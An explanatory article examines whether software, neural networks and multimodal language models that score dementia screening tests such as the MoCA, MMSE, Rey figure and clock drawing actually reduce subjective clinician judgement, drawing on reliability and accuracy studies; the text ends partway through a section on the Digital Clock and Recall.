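# Whether AI-scored conversation tests and computerised cognitive tests reduce subjective clinician judgement in dementia screening

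## Where judgement enters a dementia screening test

Dementia screening uses short tests, most of them ten minutes or less, to find people who may have a cognitive impairment and need a fuller assessment. A clinician or a trained assistant asks the questions, marks the answers, adds up the points and compares the total with a cut-off, the score at which a result counts as positive. In newer systems, software does some of this work, such as timing a drawing on a tablet or marking a recorded answer. Developers often describe the result as objective, meaning it no longer depends on who gave the test. Whether that is true depends on which decisions people still make, either in the consulting room or earlier, when they design the software.

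Dementia is a decline in one or more mental abilities, such as memory or language, that interferes with a person's independence in daily life. Mild cognitive impairment (MCI) is a measurable decline that does not yet interfere with independence. The distinction therefore depends on a judgement about daily functioning rather than on a test score. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), in *Cognitive Impairment in Older Adults* (2020), cites a review in which 32% of people with MCI developed dementia over five years, and other studies in which 10% to 40% returned to normal cognition over four to five years. Estimates of the share of people over 65 with MCI range from 3% to 42%, partly because researchers use different diagnostic criteria.

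A positive screening result is a reason to investigate further. A diagnosis can require blood tests, brain imaging, and a medical and neuropsychological examination. The USPSTF, which advises American doctors on preventive care, uses "screening" only for testing people with no recognised symptoms. Researchers studying the tests use the word more loosely, and often recruit people whose memory already worries them or their families. In 2020 the USPSTF found too little evidence to say whether screening people without recognised symptoms does more good than harm. It has begun an update and published a *Final Research Plan* (2025) for it.

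### The MoCA and the MMSE

Two paper tests dominate the field. *Early cognitive screening for individuals on the dementia continuum* (Urian, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 258 articles from 2004 to 2024 and found the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) in 164 and the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA) in 93. Both tests are scored out of 30. The MMSE gives ten points for knowing the time and place and only one for drawing. The MoCA was designed for milder impairment and has harder memory and drawing tasks: recalling five words after a delay, and drawing a clock, a cube, and a trail between numbers and letters.

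Some items require no judgement from the marker. A patient's answer to "what is today's date?" is either right or wrong, and under the test's official instructions, *Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA)* (Nasreddine, 2017), a patient who is one day out gets no point. Marking the cube item does require judgement. The patient copies a line drawing of a cube for one point. The copy must look three-dimensional, with no line missing or added. Its lines must be "relatively parallel" and similar in length, and they must meet with "little or no space" between them. Two careful examiners can follow these rules and still give the same cube different marks.

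Scoring rules also vary between versions of the same test. In the MMSE, the patient copies two overlapping pentagons. CME Outfitters' *Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE)* requires ten angles and an intersection, and has the examiner ignore tremor and rotation. ARIC's *Mini-Mental State Exam (MME)*, a version from a large American cohort study, also has the examiner ignore minor gaps and self-correction. A copy with a small gap at one corner clearly passes on the ARIC form, but examiners could disagree about whether it passes on the CME Outfitters form.

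Raters make errors even on items that need no judgement. In *Identifying and Addressing Common Rater Errors in MMSE Administration and Scoring*, Machizawa, Barbati and colleagues (2025) reviewed 10,203 MMSEs from two Alzheimer's drug trials. They flagged 26.8% for mistakes in giving the test and 27.0% for mistakes in marking it. The most common mistakes were on the questions about where the patient is, which seem purely factual. A flagged test departed from protocol but did not necessarily have a wrong total score. Software could plausibly prevent many of these mistakes, which would improve testing even where there is no subjectivity to remove.

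### One patient, five steps

In an invented example, a doctor's practice gives the MoCA to a 78-year-old woman with eleven years of schooling, whose daughter has noticed missed appointments.

Judgement first enters when the examiner gives the test. The examiner reads the memory words at one per second, may repeat an instruction once, and keeps clocks out of sight while the patient draws one, but still decides how warmly to encourage the patient and how long to wait before moving on. Judgement is more obvious in the MMSE. If a patient "cannot or will not" count down from 100 in sevens, the examiner asks for WORLD spelled backwards instead, and the examiner has to decide when that condition is met. *The Role of Brief Global Cognitive Tests and Neuropsychological Expertise* cites evidence that scores can differ dramatically between specialists and non-specialists, even when the non-specialists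 are trained. One suggested reason is that specialists know how to draw out a patient's full effort.

Then someone marks the answers. Suppose the patient earns 21 points on everything except the cube, and one edge of her cube leans. The MoCA adds a point because she has twelve years of education or fewer, so her total is 23 if the marker accepts the cube and 22 if not.

The third step is to compare that total with a cut-off or with norms, the scores of healthy people like her. Under the original rule, where anything below 26 is positive, she is positive with or without the point for the cube. Later researchers proposed a cut-off of 23, and there the result depends on whether the scorer accepts the cube's leaning edge. Muller, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Montreal Cognitive Assessment at the Framingham Heart Study*, found published cut-offs for MCI ranging from 18.5 to 27. They also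 produced new norms from 2,637 unimpaired participants in a long-running American population study. The average score was 24.69, which is below the original cut-off. Among participants aged 70 or over with no education beyond high school, it was 20.79. Her total is above this average for her peers, whether or not she gets the point for the cube.

Those norms need some care because the group that matches her contained only 14 people, and participants took the MoCA during a four-to-five-hour health examination, so tiredness may have lowered their scores. Low scores in the study were not reliable signs of impairment. Of the 47 participants who scored under 18, fuller testing and clinical review had already found ten to be unimpaired, and the other 37 were still awaiting follow-up. In this example the choice of comparison matters much more than the cube does, because the same test sheet can be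 a clear positive, a borderline case or an above-average performance depending on the comparison used.

Next the doctor weighs the score against the history. The Alzheimer's Association, in *Implementing Brief Cognitive Assessments in Adults Aged 55 and Older*, tells primary care doctors to look for thyroid trouble, infection, poor nutrition, medicines and mental illness that might explain a low score, but warns that finding one does not rule out dementia. The doctor may have to weigh a daughter's account of missed appointments, which may suggest dementia, against a new sleeping tablet, which might explain the score. Nasreddine lets anyone who can follow the instructions give the MoCA, but says only a health professional with expertise in cognition should interpret it.

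Finally, the doctor decides what to do. The Alzheimer's Association's workflow offers repeat testing in six months or further evaluation for "possible impairment", and care planning with referral for "clear impairment", but it gives no score that separates the two. If the doctor refers the patient, the specialist faces similar choices. The Association's *Implementing Early Dementia Diagnosis in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes tiers of assessments that clinicians select to suit each patient.

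### What software measures, and what it learns from

The MoCA and the MMSE are score-based tests, meaning the result is the number of correct answers or points for the finished response. Software can also record process features, which measure how the patient produced the response, such as pauses, speed or the order of pen strokes.

*Digital assessment of cognition in neurodegenerative disease* (2024), a study of a ten-minute iPad test, describes earlier work in which memory-clinic patients said digits backwards. Every group scored 100% by the usual count, but the time patients took to produce each digit distinguished those with MCI from those without it. In clock drawing, two patients can earn the same three MoCA points even if one hesitated for several seconds between finishing the numbers and starting the hands. A digital pen records that hesitation. In studies the same paper reviews,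 such pauses helped distinguish Alzheimer's disease from vascular dementia, which results from damage to the brain's blood supply.

David Libon and Rodney Swenson, who develop digital tests, emphasise these delays in Patient Care's *Why Should Primary Care Clinicians Shift to AI-Powered Cognitive Assessment* because, they argue, a human observer cannot perceive them. That seems right, but it complicates the argument that digital tests reduce subjectivity. If clinicians never marked the pauses, timing them adds a new measurement rather than replacing a clinician's judgement, and there is no clinician's mark to check it against.

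The check has to come from somewhere else, so researchers face a sixth decision, which is what diagnosis, test or biomarker to treat as the truth (the reference standard). In *A pilot study of at-home online cognitive screening prior to primary care*, the main reference standard for an online test was a MoCA that research staff gave in the clinic. Any leniency in scoring the MoCA's cube drawing therefore affects the standard used to judge the online test. Urian and colleagues note that developers often treat the MMSE and MoCA as reliable reference points on little comparative evidence. A specialist's diagnosis is a better standard, but it also involves judgement. The organisations that publish criteria for MCI disagree about how much weight to give to clinical judgement, test performance and daily activities.

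When the software learns its scoring rule from examples, choosing those examples is a seventh decision. Urian and colleagues, some of whom work for the testing company Creyos, trained a two-task screener on data from 2,859 healthy people in the company's online database and 1,856 patients from neurology clinics. A learning algorithm can use any difference between such groups to tell them apart, even one unrelated to cognition. This is one reason *Acceptable standards for clinic-based digital cognitive assessments*, by Thompson, Gaster and Hammers, recommends that developers validate a digital test in the population that will use it.

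### Measuring agreement and accuracy

Inter-rater reliability is how closely different people, or a person and a machine, agree when they mark the same response. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of responses to which both give the same mark. It flatters the raters when one mark is much commoner than the other. Suppose two examiners each pass 90 out of 100 cubes, and they agree on 90 of the 100. If each had passed cubes at random at that rate, they would both pass a cube 81% of the time and both fail it 1% of the time, so they would agree on 82% by luck. Kappa corrects for this:

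κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

In *Digital assessment of cognition in neurodegenerative disease*, 47 of the 77 patients also had a full paper-based assessment, which put 10 of them in a dementia group, 22 in a group with milder impairment and 15 in an unimpaired group. The iPad test put 42 of the 47 (89%) in the same group as the paper assessment did. With groups of these sizes, chance alone would produce only about 36% agreement, so κ is roughly 0.83. The percentage agreement is almost the same as for the imaginary cubes, but κ is nearly twice as high.

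For scores on a scale, such as a MoCA total, researchers measure agreement between raters with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the people tested. At an ICC of 1, none of the variation comes from the raters. In *Effect of a multimodal training on the ability of medical students*, a neuropsychologist and a geriatrician graded students on how well they gave an MMSE. The ICC for their grades was 1 for the parts that followed a checklist and 0.68 for the quality of the doctor–patient relationship.

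Test–retest reliability is how stable a person's score is when they repeat the test and their condition has not changed. In *Practice effect and test-retest reliability of the Mini-Mental State Examination-2*, raters gave one group of people with dementia the same form twice, two weeks apart. Researchers have to watch for practice effects, because people may do better the second time just from having seen the questions.

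A test's accuracy is measured against a reference standard. Sensitivity is the share of impaired people whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of unimpaired people whom it clears. The USPSTF pooled 14 studies and put the MMSE's sensitivity to dementia at 0.89 and its specificity at 0.90. A patient whom the test flags will want to know how likely she is to be impaired. That probability is the positive predictive value (PPV), which also depends on how common dementia is among the people tested. The table applies the USPSTF's figures to 1,000 people in each age group, assuming that the MMSE is equally accurate at every age.

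| Age | With dementia | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65–74 | 32 | 28 | 97 | 23% |
| 75–84 | 99 | 88 | 90 | 49% |
| 85 and over | 293 | 261 | 71 | 79% |

A positive result is therefore probably a false alarm for dementia at age 70, but probably not at age 90. Some of the people wrongly flagged may have mild cognitive impairment. More consistent marking would not change this unless it also improved the test's sensitivity or specificity.

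The AUC is the probability that a test ranks a random impaired person as more impaired than a random unimpaired one, so 0.5 is chance. *Diagnostic accuracy of a self-administered digital cognitive test battery* gives an AUC of 0.86 for a test called BraincheX in distinguishing people with early Alzheimer's disease from healthy people with no sign of amyloid, a protein that builds up in the disease. An AUC does not depend on a cut-off, which makes it convenient for comparing tests, but a clinic still has to choose a cut-off. Comparing clear patients with clearly healthy people also leaves out the doubtful cases, for whom a screening test would be most useful.

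### The claim that software removes subjectivity

*Digital assessment of cognition in neurodegenerative disease* makes the strongest form of the claim, listing "the absence of subjectivity with respect to test administration and scoring" among the benefits of digital testing. Six of its eleven authors work for, advise or receive royalties from Linus Health, which sells digital cognitive tests. These ties are a reason to check what the software did, though they don't make the claim wrong. The iPad spoke all the instructions, although a trained examiner supervised, and the software marked everyone by the same rules.

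People wrote those rules, however. One part of the test asks the patient to name as many animals as possible in a minute, and one of its scores measures how closely each animal relates to the one before. To compute it, the researchers coded every animal on six attributes, such as big or small and foreign or local. Whether a goat is big is a matter of opinion. The researchers decided it once, in advance, for every patient, which does make the scoring more consistent, but "absence" is too strong a word.

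Others make the claim less absolutely, or apply it to different steps. Tariot, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Clinical Adoption of Digital Cognitive Assessments*, list "subjective administration and scoring" among the faults of paper tests. Lisa McGuire of the Gerontological Society of America, quoted in the society's *Using Digital Cognitive Assessments for Dementia Diagnosis*, says that paper screening introduces "a level of subjectivity and coarseness" into the data. Paper tests are still the norm, with 88% of family doctors in one survey using them and 3% using digital ones (Patient Care, *Digital Tools Could Improve Dementia Diagnosis in Primary Care Settings*, 2026). Urian and colleagues credit automated scoring with reducing bias in interpreting findings as well as in marking. The BraincheX researchers also expect automated scoring to make their test more objective,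 though an experienced psychologist supported the sessions in their study.

The claim looks weakest when applied to interpreting results. Practical Neurology's *Digital Cognitive Assessments for Dementia*, a broadly favourable review of digital tests, accepts that automated scoring can save time and prevent errors. But it warns that a ready-made report may make history, imaging and laboratory tests seem unnecessary. It also cautions against assuming that a digital version of a paper test is as reliable as the original, or comparing its scores with the original's norms.

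### Three things "objective" can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "objective". It can mean that a test's marking is repeatable, so the same recording always gets the same score. It can mean that the scores are stable, so the same person gets much the same result on another day. Or it can mean that the test is valid, so the score measures impairment and not something else.

Fixed rules all but guarantee that scoring software marks the same answers the same way. A patient's score can still change from one test to the next, because the patient's performance varies. An early smartphone test of mental speed had a test–retest correlation of 0.73, which reviewers in Practical Neurology call strong. On the usual interpretation, that still means about a quarter of the variation in scores did not reflect lasting differences between people.

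Automated scoring does not guarantee validity either. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on the Pitt corpus, the largest public collection of speech recordings for Alzheimer's research, in which patients and healthy people describe a picture. The network told the two groups apart with 97.2% accuracy. When they trained it on only the silences, accuracy was 98.9%. Pause length, which can be a sign of impairment, cannot explain this result because the researchers had joined the silences together and discarded their lengths. In another test, a network trained on the participants' speech classified them correctly 83.1% of the time from the interviewer's voice.

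Liu and colleagues concluded that background noise and other recording conditions differed between the two groups. When they removed steady noise and evened out the volume, accuracy fell to 63.1% on the silences and 82% on the full recordings, so the speech does seem to contain usable information. The original network would have classified any one recording the same way every time, but largely on the basis of the recording conditions.

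The problem also occurs in some other collections. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise*, ran similar checks on five other sets of clinical recordings, covering depression, Parkinson's disease, stuttering and dysarthria (slurred speech from poor muscle control), but not dementia. The results were mixed. With one type of audio analysis, silence scored higher than the full recordings on the dysarthria set (0.90 against 0.87, where 1 is perfect) but much lower on one of the two Parkinson's sets (0.46 against 0.74). Everyone in the stuttering set stutters, so Jouaiti and Ma instead tested whether the program could identify where each recording was made, and it scored 0.89 from the silences alone.

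## How consistently clinicians mark paper tests, and how a neural network compares

A drawing stays on paper, so a second person can mark it later without knowing the first mark. Cumming, Lowe and colleagues (2020) report such a check in *The AVERT MoCA Data*. In AVERT, a trial of very early rehabilitation after stroke, 102 assessors marked the MoCA. One independent rater then re-marked the drawing items on 1,119 participants' score sheets, blind to the original marks.

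| MoCA item | Agreement | κ | Implied chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trail-making | 97% | 0.94 | 50% |
| Cube | 90% | 0.80 | 50% |
| Clock contour | 92% | 0.49 | 84% |
| Clock numbers | 89% | 0.67 | 67% |
| Clock hands | 72% | 0.46 | 48% |

The last column comes from rearranging the kappa formula:

chance agreement = (observed agreement − κ) / (1 − κ)

Chance agreement on the clock contour was (0.92 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or about 84%, because almost everyone can draw a passable circle. The markers could therefore exceed chance by at most 16 percentage points, and they exceeded it by 8, so κ is about a half. Chance agreement on the cube was only 50%, so almost the same percentage agreement gives a much higher κ.

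The clock hands are different because raw agreement was also poor. Chance agreement below 50% is possible only if one marker passes more than half of the drawings and the other fewer than half. The independent rater was stricter on this item, so the original assessors must have given the point to most patients and the independent rater to a minority.

Cumming and colleagues concluded that the discrepancies were typically errors in the original marking rather than borderline judgements. The marking rules make this plausible. *MoCA Instructions English 7.3* (2018) requires two hands that jointly show the right time, an hour hand clearly shorter than the minute hand, and a junction close to the centre of the clock. A patient who draws two equally long hands pointing at the right numbers should not get the point, but an assessor who checks only the time will award it. The independent rater was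 also stricter on every other item except the contour, as one would expect if assessors were overlooking conditions. Some of the gap could still be due to that rater's severity, since there was no third marker to resolve the disagreements.

### Training and double-checking

If most disagreements are mistakes, a clinic can reduce them without AI. Cumming and colleagues advise trial organisers to stress the scoring rules to assessors and to have someone check the marks independently, especially for the clock hands.

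Two small British projects on the ACE-III, a 100-point test that includes drawing a cube and a clock, suggest that ordinary clinics have the same problem. In *Improving Accuracy of ACE-III Marking*, Moltu, Tun and colleagues (2025) checked 45 recent tests from one community mental health team against the official guide and found marking errors in 25. Nine tests had errors in marking the cube and eight in marking the clock. The team then planned practice sessions and regular retraining. *A Quality Improvement Project* (Tyson, 2024) reports that another team marked more accurately in the six months after a neuropsychologist trained them, but it gives no figures.

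Double-checking test scores helps only if someone corrects the errors it finds. Connor, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Rater Errors on Cognitive Instruments in a Clinical Trial Setting*, describe a memory-drug trial at 21 North American sites, where neuropsychologists reviewed 275 sets of tests given by 28 raters. The reviewers later followed up a sample of 172 errors they had queried. Site staff had never corrected 27 of them, and had corrected another 13 on paper but not in the trial's database.

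Drawings caused few marking errors in that trial. The reviewers found 81 errors in 275 MMSEs, but only three concerned the copied figure, and about half were paperwork slips such as a missing age. Most marking errors were in story recall and vocabulary. In story recall, the patient repeats a short story and the rater credits each element remembered. Some elements need an exact word, while others allow substitutes if the context is right. On the 150 story recall tests where raters had written down the patient's words in full, the reviewers disagreed with 510 marks, or 3.4 per test. In 363 of these cases the rater had withheld credit for a correct answer, whereas raters' errors in AVERT mostly favoured the patient.

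The vocabulary test had 162 errors in 46 fully reviewed tests. Raters gave 73 answers one point too many, nearly all of them vague answers that should have prompted a follow-up question. These marking errors began when the person giving the test didn't ask that question, and software that marks only the written answer would come too late to prevent that mistake.

Many of the story-recall errors were on answers that the manual lists as examples, so the raters had a rule and did not apply it. Training might fix this, but a few experienced raters told the reviewers that their own decision made more sense than the manual's and that they did not want to follow the manual. More training may not change how these raters mark, which seems a better argument for automated marking than carelessness is. Connor and colleagues suggest recording the sessions and having a few highly trained people mark them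 centrally, which would also address this problem. They doubt that a tablet alone would help, since a rater who cannot keep up with a patient's list of words on paper will not keep up on a screen either.

### When specialists use their own judgement

The MoCA has marking rules, but many clinicians rate clock drawings by eye. In *Clock Drawing Test Ratings by Dementia Specialists*, four neurologists and a nurse practitioner rated 150 clocks this way. The clocks came in equal numbers from healthy people, people with MCI and people with Alzheimer's disease. The specialists' agreement had a κ of 0.85 when they classed each clock as normal or abnormal, and an ICC of 0.92 when they rated its impairment from 0 to 10.

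These figures are excellent, but they overstate the reliability of a single specialist's score, and most patients are seen by only one specialist. Before the analysis, the specialists re-rated any clock on which their scores were more than five points apart, and scores for nine clocks still differed by six points or more afterwards. Correlations between pairs of specialists ranged from 0.64 to 0.82, and an ICC of 0.92 is about what one would expect for the average of five such raters.

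Pooling the specialists' opinions improved accuracy for Alzheimer's disease. Individual specialists flagged 75% of the patients' clocks on average, while the majority verdict flagged 84% and also cleared slightly more of the healthy people. Pooling barely helped for MCI, where the average specialist flagged 47% of the patients' clocks and the majority verdict flagged 50%. Many people with MCI evidently draw the clock well, and neither a person nor a machine can detect impairment from a finished drawing that shows no sign of it.

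### How a network marks the Rey–Osterrieth figure

The most detailed comparison between clinicians and a neural network uses the Rey–Osterrieth complex figure, an abstract line drawing that patients copy and later redraw from memory. Neuropsychologists use it more in fuller assessments than in quick screening. The figure has 18 elements, each worth up to two points, for a maximum of 36. An element loses marks if it is distorted or misplaced. Marking takes up to 15 minutes, and clinicians differ over how much distortion to allow.

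Langer, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A deep learning approach for automated scoring of the Rey–Osterrieth complex figure*, collected 20,225 drawings by healthy people and patients with a range of neurological and psychiatric conditions. They trained a convolutional neural network, a program that learns visual patterns from examples, to mark each of the figure's 18 elements separately. The total score is the sum of these marks, and a clinician can see from the individual marks where a patient lost points.

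At the start of training, the marks are little better than guesses. The training program compares them with the correct marks, adjusts the filters slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this with thousands of drawings. Langer and colleagues built two versions. One assigns one of the four permitted marks (0, 0.5, 1 and 2). The other predicts a number, and its training penalises large errors more heavily than small ones. For each element, the final system uses whichever version did better on a separate set of drawings. The researchers also trained it on blurred, tilted and rotated copies, because clinicians will photograph the drawings by hand.

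The marks treated as correct came from about 5,000 internet workers. A web application trained them and then asked three yes-or-no questions about each element of a drawing: whether it was recognisable, in the right place and drawn correctly. About 13 workers marked each drawing. The researchers took the median mark for each element and added the medians to get the drawing's total.

On 4,045 drawings held back from training, the network's total differed from the crowd's by 1.11 points on average. Clinicians at six clinics had marked 4,030 of the drawings, one clinician per drawing, and their totals differed from the crowd's by 2.15 points. The researchers then collected 2,498 new drawings for a study whose plan they had registered in advance, and the network's average error on these was 1.13 points.

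### Whether the network outperforms clinicians

Langer and colleagues conclude that the network "outperforms both amateur raters and clinicians", which is true by their measure, but the measure favours the network. The network had learned to predict the crowd's median, and the researchers then tested how well it did so. The clinicians had marked the drawings as part of their work, without knowing how a crowd would mark them. Whenever they read the rules differently from the crowd, the difference counted as the clinicians' error.

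The clinicians tended to give higher marks than the crowd. They may have been too lenient, as the AVERT assessors seem to have been, or the crowd may have been too harsh. The comparison can't show which, because it uses the crowd's marks as the correct ones. The preregistered study provides valuable evidence that the network works on new drawings, but it doesn't settle this question either, because its correct marks also came from a crowd.

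Comparing one person with an average also puts the person at a disadvantage. Taking the median of 13 marks removes most individual slips and quirks, and a network trained on medians learns to give the typical mark, while a single clinician's mark still contains that clinician's quirks. Individual crowd workers have quirks too, and their marks were 2.41 points from the median on average. The clinicians were somewhat closer to the crowd's median than a typical crowd worker was.

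One of the journal's reviewers questioned the choice of the crowd median. Langer and colleagues replied that tiredness or contact with the patient may sway clinicians, that they had clinicians' marks for only about a fifth of the drawings, and that doctors also treat a consensus of several opinions as a benchmark. These are good reasons to train the network on the crowd's marks, but weaker reasons to rank clinicians by them. The crowd was also not independent of clinical judgement, because the researchers excluded workers who disagreed too often with clinicians at the University Hospital Zurich on a shared set of drawings. The network's marks therefore partly reflect the Zurich clinicians' standards.

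A fairer test would have several experts mark the same drawings and use their consensus as the reference standard. *Automated versus human scoring of the Rey-Osterrieth Complex Figure Test* (2026), a review of the field, describes one such test, in which Park and colleagues trained a network on 20,040 drawings and tested it on 150 others that five psychologists had marked. The network's average error was about 0.64 points, and its scores correlated with the experts' scores about as well as those scores correlated with one another. This is evidence that a network can match experts, but not that it is better than they are. Matching them is already useful, because a network takes seconds and gives the same image the same mark every time.

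### Unusual drawings

The review found only five studies since 2015 that compared automated Rey scoring with human scoring. It also reported that independent teams had not tested most of the systems on outside data, and that unusual drawings caused problems. Webb and colleagues wrote a program that applies geometric rules to figures drawn on a tablet. Its scores agreed closely with those of human markers (ICC about 0.83) and differed mainly on atypical drawings. Guerrero-Martín and colleagues compared several networks with two experts. The best network matched or beat the experts on high-scoring drawings, but the experts were better on low-scoring ones.

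This weakness matters because low-scoring drawings often come from the patients whom a wrong mark could harm most. It is also unsurprising, because good copies all resemble the original, whereas a score of 10 can come from many different combinations of missing, bent and misplaced elements, and researchers have fewer low-scoring drawings to train on. More data may help, since Guerrero-Martín and colleagues had only 528 drawings, while Langer and colleagues had nearly 40 times as many and found errors of similar size across the whole range of scores. The review recommends that software mark routine drawings and pass unusual ones to a clinician.

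### Networks that mark clocks

Clock drawing is much closer to everyday screening, and researchers have proposed automated marking to reduce subjectivity there too. *Automatic dementia screening and scoring by applying deep learning on clock-drawing tests* (Chen, Stromer and colleagues, 2020) presents its network as a way to avoid errors that come from experts' "personal judgments". *Attentive pairwise interaction network for AI-assisted clock drawing test assessment* reports that scorers disagree most about whether a clock is normal or has minor errors, a distinction that is close to the pass/fail cutoff on many screening tests.

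The best evidence comes from the National Health and Aging Trends Study, an American survey of people aged 65 and over. Participants draw a clock each year, and trained lay coders score it from 0 (unrecognisable) to 5 (accurate). In *Using Deep Learning Neural Networks to Improve Dementia Detection*, Hu, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained networks on clocks scored by the survey's eight most reliable coders, then tested the networks on 219 clocks that two neuropsychology fellows had also scored. They measured agreement with weighted κ, which counts a near miss as partial agreement. The best network's agreement with the two fellows averaged 0.81, compared with 0.76 for the lay coders. The fellows agreed with each other at 0.81.

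The network therefore agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, so a higher score against either of them would mean little. It also agreed with the experts better than the lay coders did, even though it had learned from lay coders' marks. As with the Rey figure, this is probably because learning from many markers averages out their individual errors. It would not remove errors that the coders share, and Hu and colleagues warn that a network can learn these. In simply separating impaired clocks from unimpaired ones, the lay coders matched the experts slightly more often than the network did (98.1% against 97.0%). The survey has used the network in its annual coding since 2022.

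Hu and colleagues also show that using a neural network can shift a judgement from the marker to the designer, who has to decide how strict a standard the network applies to every clock. One setting in the training formula sets the penalty for marking a clock too high relative to marking it too low. With equal penalties, the network marked 15% of clocks too high. A heavier penalty for high marks reduced this to 9%, but also reduced the share of exactly correct marks from 76.7% to 74.6%. A screening programme that wants to miss fewer impaired people might choose the heavier penalty, while one worried about false alarms might choose equal penalties.

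A different approach produced weaker results on the MoCA's clock items. Handzlik, Richmond and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable automated evaluation of the clock drawing task for memory impairment screening*, used software to measure 19 features of each clock, such as how circular the outline was and the ratio between the lengths of the hands. A second program turned those measurements into marks. The clocks came from people who had responded to the World Trade Center attacks. Two staff members marked each clock and a third settled disagreements, so the human marks were unusually careful. The table compares the software's accuracy with the AVERT figures and with the accuracy of a rule that gives every patient the point.

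| Part of the clock | AVERT: two people agree | Program matches human mark | Everyone gets the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contour | 92% | 92.2% | 89.6% |
| Numbers | 89% | 89.1% | 89.2% |
| Hands | 72% | 69.1% | 59.8% |

The program's accuracy appears close to a human assessor's, but is misleading for the numbers and contour because most people draw these parts correctly, just as raw agreement was misleading in AVERT. On the numbers, the program was no more accurate than giving everybody the point, and on the contour it was less than three percentage points more accurate. It did clearly better than this only on the hands, where it was still wrong on nearly a third of clocks. The program could use fewer than half of the roughly 15,000 clocks collected, partly because many scans were blurred or badly labelled.

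The measurements may be more useful than the marks. Handzlik and colleagues report that the measurements predicted who would later develop MCI better than human clock scores did. This comparison avoids treating human marks as the truth, because whether someone later develops MCI does not depend on how anyone marked their clock.

### General-purpose language models as markers

Language models that accept images can mark a clock from written instructions, without training on clocks. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) gave 597 clocks from the same American survey to GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, all since replaced by newer models. GPT-5 came within one point of the human mark on 92% of clocks, about the same as a network trained on the survey (91%), but its average error was larger, at 0.67 points against the network's 0.52. Only the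 trained network had learned from the survey's coders, so this comparison is uneven in the same way as the one between Langer's network and the clinicians.

The language models gave too few scores at either end of the scale. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 clocks that coders had scored 0, and gave full marks to only 22% of the clocks that deserved them. Showing it 30 marked examples raised the 22% to 52%, but it still over-marked most of the worst clocks. Zhang and colleagues regard this as a danger for screening, but their cut-off counts any score of 3 or below as impaired, so scoring a clock 1 instead of 0, or 4 instead of 5, doesn't change the screening result.

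The boundary between 3 and 4 matters more, and the models differed greatly there despite identical instructions. Of the clocks that human coders had passed, GPT-5 also passed 81%, Claude 4 Sonnet 31% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 28%. A clinic's choice among these models would therefore greatly affect how strictly its tests were marked.

Using two models could help identify the doubtful cases. Hsu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models*, tried this on a simpler task, reading scores from scanned MMSE, MoCA and Mini-Cog forms (the Mini-Cog combines a clock drawing with word recall). If two models agreed on everything on a page, the system accepted the result. Otherwise, a person checked it. Accuracy rose from 88% to 97.5%, and people had to check only about a third of the pages. The same arrangement could pass unusual drawings to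 a clinician. However, it would miss errors that both models make, and all the models Zhang and colleagues tested avoided the ends of the scale.

### RoCA, a test built to reproduce paper results

Patients take the Rapid Online Cognitive Assessment (RoCA) by themselves, and a neural network marks it. Howard, Johnson and colleagues designed it to reproduce the screening results of the ACE-III and the MoCA (*The Rapid Online Cognitive Assessment for the Detection of Neurocognitive Disorder*, 2025). The patient copies a cube and a pair of overlapping infinity signs and draws a clock, all on a touchscreen, in about two and a half minutes. The network marks each drawing right or wrong. The clock is worth five points, the cube two and the infinity signs one.

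Howard and colleagues tested RoCA on 46 patients from neurology clinics, whose average age was only 49. The network's scoring of the drawings matched a clinician's 95% of the time. To assess RoCA's overall result, they used a paper test as the reference standard, classing patients as impaired or unimpaired by the usual cut-off on the ACE-III (35 patients) or the MoCA (11 patients). Against that standard, RoCA had an AUC of 0.81. It flagged 16 of the 17 impaired patients (a sensitivity of 0.94), but also 10 of the 29 unimpaired patients. The researchers chose RoCA's cut-off using the same 46 patients, so it will probably perform less well on new ones.

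Three drawings cannot test everything that the paper tests cover, such as recalling words after a delay, so some disagreement was inevitable. The study also judged RoCA against the paper tests, which can be wrong themselves. The MoCA cut-off was 26, and the average unimpaired participant in the Framingham study scored below that. When a paper test wrongly labels a healthy patient as impaired, the study counts RoCA as wrong if it clears her and as correct if it makes the same mistake.

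## Scoring how a clock is drawn: the Digital Clock and Recall

RoCA and the neural networks that score clocks work from the finished drawing. The Digital Clock and Recall (DCR), an iPad test from Linus Health, also records how the patient draws the clock. Linus Health adapted the DCR from the Mini-Cog, a short paper test common in primary care, and kept its scale of 0 to 5. In a direct comparison, the DCR detected more of the impaired people than the Mini-Cog did, but also flagged more of the healthy people as impaired.

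### The Mini-Cog's rules

The examiner reads out three words and the patient repeats them. The patient then writes the numbers of a clock in a circle printed on a sheet, draws the hands at ten past eleven, and tries to recall the three words.

Each recalled word earns one point, and the clock earns two points or none. To earn the two points, the clock must have all twelve numbers, once each, in the right order and direction, with one hand pointing to the 11 and the other to the 2. Unlike in the MoCA, which is stricter, the length of the hands doesn't matter.

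The usual cut-off is 3, so a total of 0, 1 or 2 is positive. A cut-off of 4 catches more people with mild impairment and gives the clock more influence. A failed clock then always gives a positive result, whereas a patient who remembers all three words passes at a cut-off of 3 however bad the clock is.

### From pen strokes to points

The DCR keeps the three words but asks for two clocks. The patient draws the "command clock" from spoken instructions and then copies a clock shown on the screen. The command clock has no printed circle, and the patient has to remember the instructions, whereas a Mini-Cog examiner may repeat them.

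Speech recognition software transcribes the patient's recall, compares it with the three words and gives a point for each match. In the company's own check against a human transcriber, the software got about one word in twenty wrong.

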